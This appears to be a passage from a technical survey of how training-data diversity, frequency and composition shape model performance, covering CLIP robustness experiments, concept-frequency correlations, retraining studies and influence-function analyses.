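Diversity can also slow learning, as it did in the experiments with artificial facts. Behnia and colleagues traced that delay to the output layer. When they kept that layer fixed and trained only the rest of the model, high diversity no longer slowed recall.

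Different kinds of data can also interfere with one another, especially in small models, but in the tool-use experiments the worst interference came from narrow training. The original Qwen3-8B scored 38.4 on the medical-records benchmark. A version that other developers specialised for web research scored 17.8, and one that Chen and colleagues trained only on software engineering scored 14.2. Their model trained on varied tools scored 57.3.

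### When a specialised corpus wins

The software specialist still scored slightly higher on the software benchmark, with 19.5 against 18.3 for the varied model. Specialised forecasting models also beat UNICON on most systems when UNICON used its standard method of choosing examples. For rivers in Central Europe, the specialist was more accurate during high flows and in forecasts one day ahead, while UNICON was more accurate during low flows and at intermediate ranges. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. A specialised corpus is therefore a good choice when developers know what the model will face and do not need it to do much else.

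They also need enough specialised text. Sedova and colleagues point out that, in a run of fixed length, giving a scarce source a larger share means repeating it more often:

passes over the source = share of training × total training tokens / unique tokens in the source

Suppose a developer has 200 million tokens of legal text. Training only on this text would repeat it 10 times in a run of 2 billion tokens and 100 times in a run of 20 billion, whereas 15 to 20 repeats worked best in the experiments. Limiting the legal text to 20 passes would leave 80% of the longer run for other text. Selecting legal text less strictly could supply more of it and reduce the repetition, but the added documents would on average be less like the ones the model has to handle.

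## Image-text models trained on controlled datasets

Sketches are easier to tell from photographs than legal text is from other text, so researchers can remove the sketches from a set of training images and test how well a model trained on the rest handles them. Most experiments of this kind use CLIP, a method OpenAI introduced in 2021 for matching images with captions. Many newer models that answer questions about images still contain an image encoder trained in a similar way.

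### How CLIP classifies images

A CLIP model consists of an image network and a text network whose embeddings lie in the same space. At each training step, the model receives a batch of images with their captions. Training uses a contrastive objective, which moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

The finished model can sort images into classes without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A program writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is closest to the image.

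The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.3 million training images. Several other test sets contain images of ImageNet classes under a distribution shift. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet has objects against unusual backgrounds. ImageNetV2 has new photographs collected by almost the same procedure as the originals.

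### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on sketches too, so accuracy on sketches alone does not show how well a model copes with the shift. Taori and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that allows for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β is a baseline fitted to models trained on ImageNet. It gives the accuracy these models typically reach on shifted images at each level of ImageNet accuracy.

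Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that one of their CLIP models scored 68.7% on ImageNet and 50.2% on sketches. The baseline predicts about 14% on sketches at an ImageNet accuracy of about 68%, so the model's effective robustness was about 36 percentage points.

### Size, language or the images themselves

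OpenAI's CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its 400 million training images, its use of captions instead of class labels, its contrastive objective and its use of written prompts at test time. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these differences mattered.

Earlier work had suggested that dataset size was unlikely to be the cause. When researchers trained models on random subsets of a dataset, accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted images, but effective robustness stayed the same.

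To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained CLIP models on the images with this text and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Training the CLIP models starting from OpenAI's text network raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

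The team then tried the reverse, training with very little language on images known to produce robust CLIP models. They used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

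Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. In over a hundred tests of different prompts, any gain in effective robustness came with a loss of accuracy. Mixing random guesses into the predictions had the same effect.

That left the training images as the possible cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training distribution is more diverse, but they did not measure diversity, and ImageNet and YFCC differ in many other ways. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that Fang and colleagues' own image-text models were also much less accurate than OpenAI's, and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as still open.

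### Mixing web sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested whether combining several data sources gives a more robust model than any one of them, as it should if diversity causes robustness. They used six sources of 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs each, including Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and LAION, a collection drawn from Common Crawl.

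No data source was best for every distribution shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while all six sources gave the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not necessarily beat sources with minimal filtering.

Models trained on a mixture of datasets had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each dataset alone. When the total was fixed at 15 million image-text pairs, effective robustness changed smoothly as the proportions of YFCC and LAION changed. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same effective robustness as training on an equal mixture half that size. Adding a second dataset therefore made the model less robust than training on the better dataset alone. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one dataset, gave the same effective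 robustness as training on the mixture, so developers can estimate a mixture's effect without training on it.

These experiments are several years old and used small datasets, but they show that the number of data sources is a poor predictor of robustness, because a source's effect depends on the distribution shift.

### Removing images that resemble the test

A simpler explanation is that web-scale datasets already contain the test images or ones very like them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled a training image. Its accuracy was 35% for the sketches least like any training image and up to 69% for those with a duplicate.

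To test whether the similar images caused the high accuracy, the team combined a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with the ImageNet training set, giving 201 million images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that ImageNet image. They then trained a model from scratch, and repeated the procedure for the other test sets.

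| Images removed | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million close to test sketches | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million close to test renditions | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the images closest to the sketches lowered the model's effective robustness from 36 points to about 31, so similar images accounted for only a small part of that robustness.

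Training images unlike the test images contributed little to performance on the tests. The team kept only the 100 million LAION images closest to six ImageNet-related test sets, and a model trained on these roughly matched one trained on twice as many. The smaller dataset is less varied but covers the tests just as well. The result may not hold for tasks unrelated to ImageNet, where the discarded images might have been useful.

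### Removing a whole visual style

The 2023 experiment removed sketches that closely resembled a test image but left many others in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when those are removed too. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (mostly photographs), rendition (mostly sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the validation images accepted for each group were classified correctly.

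This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. It also showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 dataset after the team had removed all images similar to those in the tests.

CLIP models were trained on four datasets of 57 million images, and images of the wrong style were removed from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

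| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. Replacing nearly a quarter of the natural images with renditions restored that accuracy and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The model trained on the random sample did almost as well with an estimated 8 to 14% renditions, although that sample also contained many ambiguous images.

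On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random samples of the same size, and this gap did not close as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. But on shifts from one kind of photograph to another, the natural-image models had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Training on sketches and paintings therefore explains most of CLIP's robustness to those styles, but not its robustness to unusual photographs.

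Natural images did make renditions easier to learn. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about the best ratio of renditions to natural images, which is between 1:3 and 1:1 in the main text but between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture but different large training sets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were between 6.3% and 9.5%. If all four datasets contained plenty of renditions, differences in curation might matter little, and the result would be compatible with the removal experiment.

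### New styles and new combinations

A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats has seen dogs and sketches, but no sketches of dogs. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP could handle such combinations and whether it could transfer to a style entirely missing from training.

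They combined a base dataset of captioned photographs with images from DomainNet, which has clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings (very simple line drawings) of the same classes. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on the same classes in the same style. The results below are for sketches, with captioned ImageNet photographs as the base.

| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
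|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles raised accuracy by almost 11 points, even though the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. When added one at a time, some styles slightly lowered accuracy. Diversity therefore helped partly because some of the added styles had something in common with the test style.

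Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly reduced accuracy, so the model found a new combination of class and style harder than a new style. Kempf and colleagues suspected that if the training sketches show only cats and a few other classes, the model may learn the shortcut that every sketch belongs to one of those classes. The test offers all DomainNet classes as possible answers, so the model can label a sketch of a dog as "cat".

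They therefore replaced these sketches with ones of classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose by about 8 points, both with and without the other styles. This supports the shortcut explanation, although the new sketches also came from a different dataset and showed different objects. The small losses in the first comparison matter less than the large gain that sketches of other classes could have brought.

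Even the best model trained without sketches of the tested classes scored 7 points lower than a model trained with them. Every class and every style had appeared in training, so the data met the condition of compositional support, but an ordinary network has no built-in rule for combining classes with styles.

The main patterns also held with two other base datasets, two other image networks and a different contrastive objective. Ordinary classifiers benefited from diverse styles too, but CLIP did consistently better. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP's richer captions explain the difference, so language may matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded.

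### Shared features inside the model

Quick drawings were the exception. When the training data included all the other styles, CLIP recognised 50.7% of quick drawings from classes whose quick drawings it had seen in training, but only 1.7% of those from the remaining classes. It had learned to recognise particular drawings without connecting them to photographs or paintings of other objects.

The captions were one possible cause, because half of them named the style, as in "a quickdraw of a dog", which might lead the model to keep quick drawings separate. With neutral captions, the final embeddings of quick drawings mixed much more with those of other images, but accuracy on the missing classes was still only 0.7%.

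The team then examined the layers before the final embedding. For each class and style, they identified the neurons that most affected the answer and the strongest connections between them. The average similarity between the circuits for quick drawings and those for other styles was 0.218, lower than the 0.268 among the other styles. The model apparently processed quick drawings in a partly separate way, which worked only for classes it had learned in that style.

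When generalisation succeeded, the final embeddings of different styles shared more features. Adding four other styles to the photographs increased the overlap between the most important features of different styles by 7.1 points for clip art and 4.1 points for sketches. Kempf and colleagues conclude that success requires shared features and circuits. However, their evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether making a model share circuits improves its accuracy.

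### Colours, positions and other combinations

Many plausible combinations of objects and attributes are also rare or absent in large datasets, as Uselis and colleagues found for LAION-400M. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), however, fine-tuned CLIP models could name new combinations of colour and shape when an image contained a single object.

Variety in training data also appears to help with more complicated scenes. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) trained small models to recognise which of two objects was on the left. Training on more object categories improved accuracy, including on pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training.

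*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image-generating models on part of a grid of skill combinations, with every individual value included at least once. Covering more combinations improved results on the missing ones more than adding images of combinations already included. Henry saw no such benefit on COGS, where most training sets already contained more than half of the pairs.

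### What a hundred billion images add

Random sampling keeps the proportions of a dataset the same, but a larger sample contains more distinct examples of rare things. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. Each model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so the smallest dataset was repeated 100 times. These are the error rates of the largest model.

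| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption for a photograph (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Locating household photographs (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

The last tenfold increase made no significant difference on standard benchmarks, but it helped with images from different parts of the world and with less common languages. Telugu, for example, makes up less than 0.04% of the web. At that share, a billion pairs would include fewer than 400,000 in Telugu, and 100 billion would include fewer than 40 million.

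Developers often use an existing CLIP model to keep only images that match their captions well. This filtering improves results on standard tests, but Wang and colleagues found that it removed a disproportionate amount of culturally specific content. They also found that raising each of seven less common languages to 1% of the training data improved results on those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, with little effect on common languages.

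The extra images hardly affected PaliGemma, a newer kind of model that answers questions about images in words. Its average scores on its usual tasks differed by at most 0.3 points between the study's encoders trained on 1 billion images and those trained on 100 billion. These averages do not show whether the model handles rare cultural content better.

### Rare classes and the choice of labels

Web datasets are long-tailed, with a few very common classes and many rare ones. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how common the class is than an ordinary classifier's does. This differs from effective robustness because the test images need not come from a shifted distribution.

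The training method partly explains why CLIP is less biased towards common classes than an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch, and a batch of 1,024 captioned ImageNet images has about 600 classes. When Wen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each training step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

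More descriptive captions, larger datasets and more varied images within each class also made CLIP less dependent on class frequency, while extreme class imbalance made it more dependent. The uneven class distribution of web data therefore hurts CLIP, but other properties of the data and the training method partly offset the harm.

Feuer and Hegde (2023), in *Exploring Dataset-Scale Indicators of Data Quality*, studied class imbalance in ordinary classifiers with 100 target classes. Imbalance lowered accuracy mainly when some classes were very rare. Two of their training sets had about 100,000 images each, a similar mix of sources and a similar share of images in the largest classes. Accuracy was 79.3% with the set that had no rare classes and 73.4% with the set in which nine classes had fewer than 100 images. Those nine classes make up 9% of the classes tested, so errors on them may account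 for most of the 5.9-point drop. Cutting down the largest classes lowered accuracy because it removed useful examples without adding any to the rare classes.

They also tested whether training on additional classes would help with the original 100. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on four shifted test sets.

| Classes in training | Total images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images |
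|---|---|---|---|
| 100 target classes | 125,000 | 85.3% | 40.6% |
| Other ImageNet classes added | 1.3 million | 90.7% | 46.8% |
| OpenImages classes added | 1.2 million | 91.5% | 50.2% |
| Computer-generated fractals added | 1 million | 85.4% | 40.2% |

Images of unrelated objects improved the classifier, but a similar number of fractal images had almost no effect. The number of classes therefore cannot predict the benefit without some measure of what the images show.

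### Captions as labels

Many of the web captions that CLIP learns from describe their images badly. Fang and colleagues knew the true class of each image, so they could compare captions directly. A model trained on the full Flickr text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing that text with simple captions that named the correct class raised accuracy to 50.5%, but it did not improve effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

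Removing poor captions was less effective than replacing them. Filtering for English captions removed a fifth of the dataset and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 26.5%. The cleaner text did not make up for the lost images. Strict filtering could similarly hurt language models when text was scarce.

Developers can also have a model write new captions. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) raised benchmark scores by mixing synthetic and original captions in pools of 12.8 million to 1.28 billion pairs. The synthetic captions were less diverse as a whole, which is a reason to keep some of the originals. The best way to filter the mixture changed with the size of the pool. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) recaptioned about 1.3 billion images because many of the original captions were still poor after careful filtering.

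### Robustness after fine-tuning

Diversity mattered much less when researchers fine-tuned the models before testing them. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained classifiers on different sets of images and fine-tuned them on about 130,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They tested the models on photographs from other cameras.

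The amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on effective robustness. Pretraining on 5,000 images was no better than no pretraining, but 25,000 helped considerably. With 60,000 or 300,000 images in total, using more classes was no better than using more images of each class. Reducing the variety within classes to a third also made no difference.

The subject of the pretraining images made little difference. Pretraining on 600 classes of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on 400 classes of animals, even though the final task was to identify animals. Fractals helped less than photographs. With 150,000 images, realistic pictures from an image generator worked about as well as real ones, but with a million, the generated ones did slightly worse.

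Pretraining with detailed labels gave somewhat higher effective robustness than pretraining with broad ones. Merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 lowered effective robustness slightly. Merging them into five lowered it more, but it was still higher than without pretraining.

After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs also lost their advantage and had the same effective robustness as models pretrained on ImageNet. One likely reason is that fine-tuning supplies many examples of the task, whereas a zero-shot model depends entirely on what its pretraining covered. The result may not apply to every distribution shift, because pretraining gave no comparable gain in effective robustness on a dataset of satellite images. Ramanujan and colleagues do not know which feature of the wildlife task explains the difference.

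## Correlations between what a corpus contains and what models can do

Researchers can study existing models whose training data are public, rather than training new models on altered corpora. They count how often a fact, number or visual concept appears in the corpus, then compare the count with the model's accuracy on test items that involve it. This method can cover thousands of concepts and very large models, but it shows only correlations.

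### Facts and numbers in language models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The other models they tested showed the same trend.

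In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte open corpus, and tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on it. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common in the corpus. Its multiplication accuracy was 78 points higher when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the rarest tenth, although even the rare numbers appeared millions of times. The gap was 17 points for addition, which the model found easier. With eight examples in the prompt, there was no gap in converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number.

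Current models multiply two-digit numbers reliably, so the sizes of these gaps are mainly of historical interest. The method has remained in use.

### Counting concepts in images and captions

The largest study of this kind, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), covers image models. It uses 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Most are class names, such as "goldfish", or nouns from test captions and prompts.

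"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" searched the training captions for each concept after reducing words to their dictionary forms. It searched the images with RAM++, a program that tags the contents of a picture, using a short description of each concept. It counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in both. In 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, the image and caption had no concept in common.

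The team compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The models had trained on five datasets ranging from 3 million to 400 million pairs. CLIP's accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count. The pattern held for both classification and matching images with captions, across different prompts, and when the counts came from images or captions alone. It was weaker for image generators, and some human ratings of their pictures did not follow it consistently.

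The table gives average classification accuracy for four CLIP models with the same image network, grouped by how many training pairs contained the concept.

| Training data | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
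| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

### What log-linear means

A log-linear relation has the form

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(count)

so each tenfold increase in the count adds *b* points. With CC-12M, accuracy rises by 31.5 points over three tenfold steps, which makes *b* about 10.5. A gain of 5 points then takes 10^(5/10.5), or about 3, times as many examples. If a concept has 100 examples, the first 5 points require 300, the next 5 require 900, and the next 5 require 2,700. For the LAION-400M model, *b* is about 6.2, and each 5 points takes about 6 times as many examples. The line is only approximate, since the three steps for CC-12M add 6.5, 13.6 and 11.4 points.

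Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more data for linear gains in performance. But they compared different concepts within fixed datasets rather than adding examples of any one concept, so their result describes a trend across concepts. It predicts the effect of collecting more pictures of a particular bird only if frequency causes the entire difference in performance between common and rare concepts.

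The table also shows that a concept's own count is not enough to predict accuracy. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 examples, the model trained on CC-3M scored 27.5% and the one trained on LAION-400M scored 61.3%. Presumably the LAION-400M model used the rest of its larger corpus to learn features that these concepts share with others. It was also about as accurate on concepts that the search never found as on those the search found up to 10 times. Either the search missed examples or the model could recognise the concepts without any. The team left the concepts with no matches out of its main charts because the search can miss examples.

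### Controls and a test of rare concepts

Models might score well on common concepts because the training set contains near-copies of the test images for those concepts. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to test images, out of about 200 million. Accuracy fell, but the log-linear trend remained. The paper's appendix says the removal was based on similarity to ImageNet images, so near-copies of images in the other test sets may have remained. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, whose mix of concepts differed from the web's.

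The Let It Wag! test set covers 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, half of which had fewer than 100 matching image-text pairs. It contains 130,000 hand-checked photographs, limited to those dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data.

All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on Let It Wag!, a test set of rare concepts, than on ImageNet. The paper's text reports drops of up to 20 points, but its full results show drops of 12 to 37 points. OpenAI's largest model scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on Let It Wag!, while the best model on Let It Wag! scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on the rare concepts. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on Let It Wag!, so the gap shrank as models improved.

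Rarity may not explain the whole gap. Many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft variants that look alike and would be hard to distinguish even with plenty of examples. The result is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that CLIP depends less on class frequency than ordinary classifiers do, because a weaker dependence can still be large.

Datasets are hard to balance because concepts appear together. In slides on the same work, Udandarao and colleagues point out that adding pictures of woodpeckers also adds pictures of trees.

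### Pairs of concepts

A common object can also appear in an unusual pairing. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how usual a pair is by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log(*p*(*a*, *b*)/(*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)))

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that both words appear in a caption. If each word appears in 1% of captions, both would appear together in 0.01% by chance. A pair that appears in 0.1% is ten times as common as expected by chance and has a high PMI. Dividing by the single-word frequencies largely separates the effect of the pairing from the effect of rare words.

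Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the lowest. An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other things onto real photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on edited photographs reduced it to 1 point on similar edits but made little difference on the generated pictures.

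Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They selected test images and captions whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all together. CLIP was about as good at finding the image for a caption with these new combinations as with familiar ones. The geometric mean of the objects' separate training frequencies predicted its success. Two objects with 100 and 1 million examples have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 each, so one rare object can lower the predicted success for a combination even when the other object is common.

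The two results differ partly because the teams defined novelty differently. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a picture of a dog, a frisbee and an umbrella as new even if each pair of these had often appeared together, whereas Qu and Xie scored each pair. CLIP may therefore handle many new combinations while doing worse on unusual pairs.

### How many mentions a fact needs

Open language models with public corpora and saved checkpoints allow more detailed studies. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. It tested whether a single linear transformation could turn the model's internal representation of any country into that of its capital, which would mean the model stores the relation in a simple, consistent form.

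Such transformations worked reliably once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough, on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this threshold was about the same early and late in training. But a model can answer correctly about facts that fall below the threshold. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

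The correlation between co-occurrence and this simple form of storage was 0.82 for OLMo-7B. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.46 for the newer OLMo 3 7B, using a different measure of how well the transformation works. The frequency of the answer alone correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.57.

Counts can also describe a whole corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares how closely the word frequencies in three corpora match those of a benchmark. On ARC-Easy, models with 3.36 billion parameters scored higher when the match was closer: 73.7% for FineWeb-Edu, 70.2% for DCLM and 60.8% for C4, an older web corpus. The closeness of the match did not predict the size of the differences in score, since DCLM and C4 matched the test almost equally well but their scores were more than 9 points apart.

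### What else could explain the correlations

Models may do worse on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder, rather than because few training documents cover them. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with people, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. However, these people could read a passage containing the answer, so the test measured how hard the questions are to understand, not how hard the facts are to remember.

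*NanoKnow* (2026) found that small open models were more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. Accuracy also generally rose with frequency when the prompt supplied the relevant text. Remembering the fact should matter much less in that case, so the correlation may arise partly because frequent answers are easier to read or produce.

Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects its errors, as Singh and Strouse (2024) found and *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) notes. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for common numbers in embedding models, but it inferred frequency from the models' internal values instead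 of counting occurrences.

Common things may also have clearer descriptions in the corpus and appear more often in tests. A model can therefore score well on average while doing poorly on rare ones. Most questions in TriviaQA, one of the datasets that Kandpal and colleagues used, concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents.

Counts of how often a corpus mentions a fact or entity are unreliable. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. Searches also miss paraphrases and alternative names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often an entity appeared under any name than with how often the name used in the question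 appeared. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with 400 million labelled mentions of 7.3 million entities, including indirect mentions such as pronouns. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts facts by sentence, which excludes documents that mention two entities far apart.

Words with several meanings make a concept seem more common in the corpus than it is, because a search for "bear" or "watch" also matches many unrelated captions. This may be why accuracy dipped for some of the most frequent concepts in the image study.

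Averaging also makes the relation look tighter than it is. Kandpal et al. and Udandarao et al. both grouped items by frequency and plotted each group's average. These averages can form a smooth line even when individual facts or concepts vary widely around it.

### Removing documents and retraining

The most direct causal test is to remove the relevant documents and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a 4.8-billion-parameter model and the C4 corpus. They chose 100 trivia questions at each frequency level and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, which removed about 30% of the corpus.

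The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly. The deleted documents therefore accounted for much of the original model's accuracy on frequent facts. Part of the drop came from training the new model for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The experiment also deleted all the relevant documents at once, so it cannot confirm how much accuracy each tenfold increase in relevant documents adds.

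Razeghi and colleagues cite two smaller experiments, by Kassner and colleagues (2020) and Wei and colleagues (2021), that did vary frequency. In both, frequency affected whether a model learned a particular fact or verb form.

### Tracing the influence of documents

Retraining without each document in turn would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a single finished model:

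influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, *L*(*x*) is the loss on the document, ∇ marks a gradient, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The study ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved short arithmetic, the slope between two points, or simple equations.

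| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The 5 million documents included answers to many of the mathematical steps, but the documents containing them had less influence. The most influential documents often demonstrated a method instead. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents. Counting how often an exact sum appears in a corpus would therefore miss much of the text that helps a model calculate.

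This is compatible with the number-frequency results, because a model can learn a general method but apply it less reliably to unfamiliar numbers. Ruis and colleagues also chose only kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

The scores are estimates that cover 2.5 billion tokens of a much larger corpus. More influential documents with exact answers could be outside the sample, although Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. They ignored the influence of fine-tuning data. In a separate check, they removed the most influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random, which supports the method but does not test it on pretraining.

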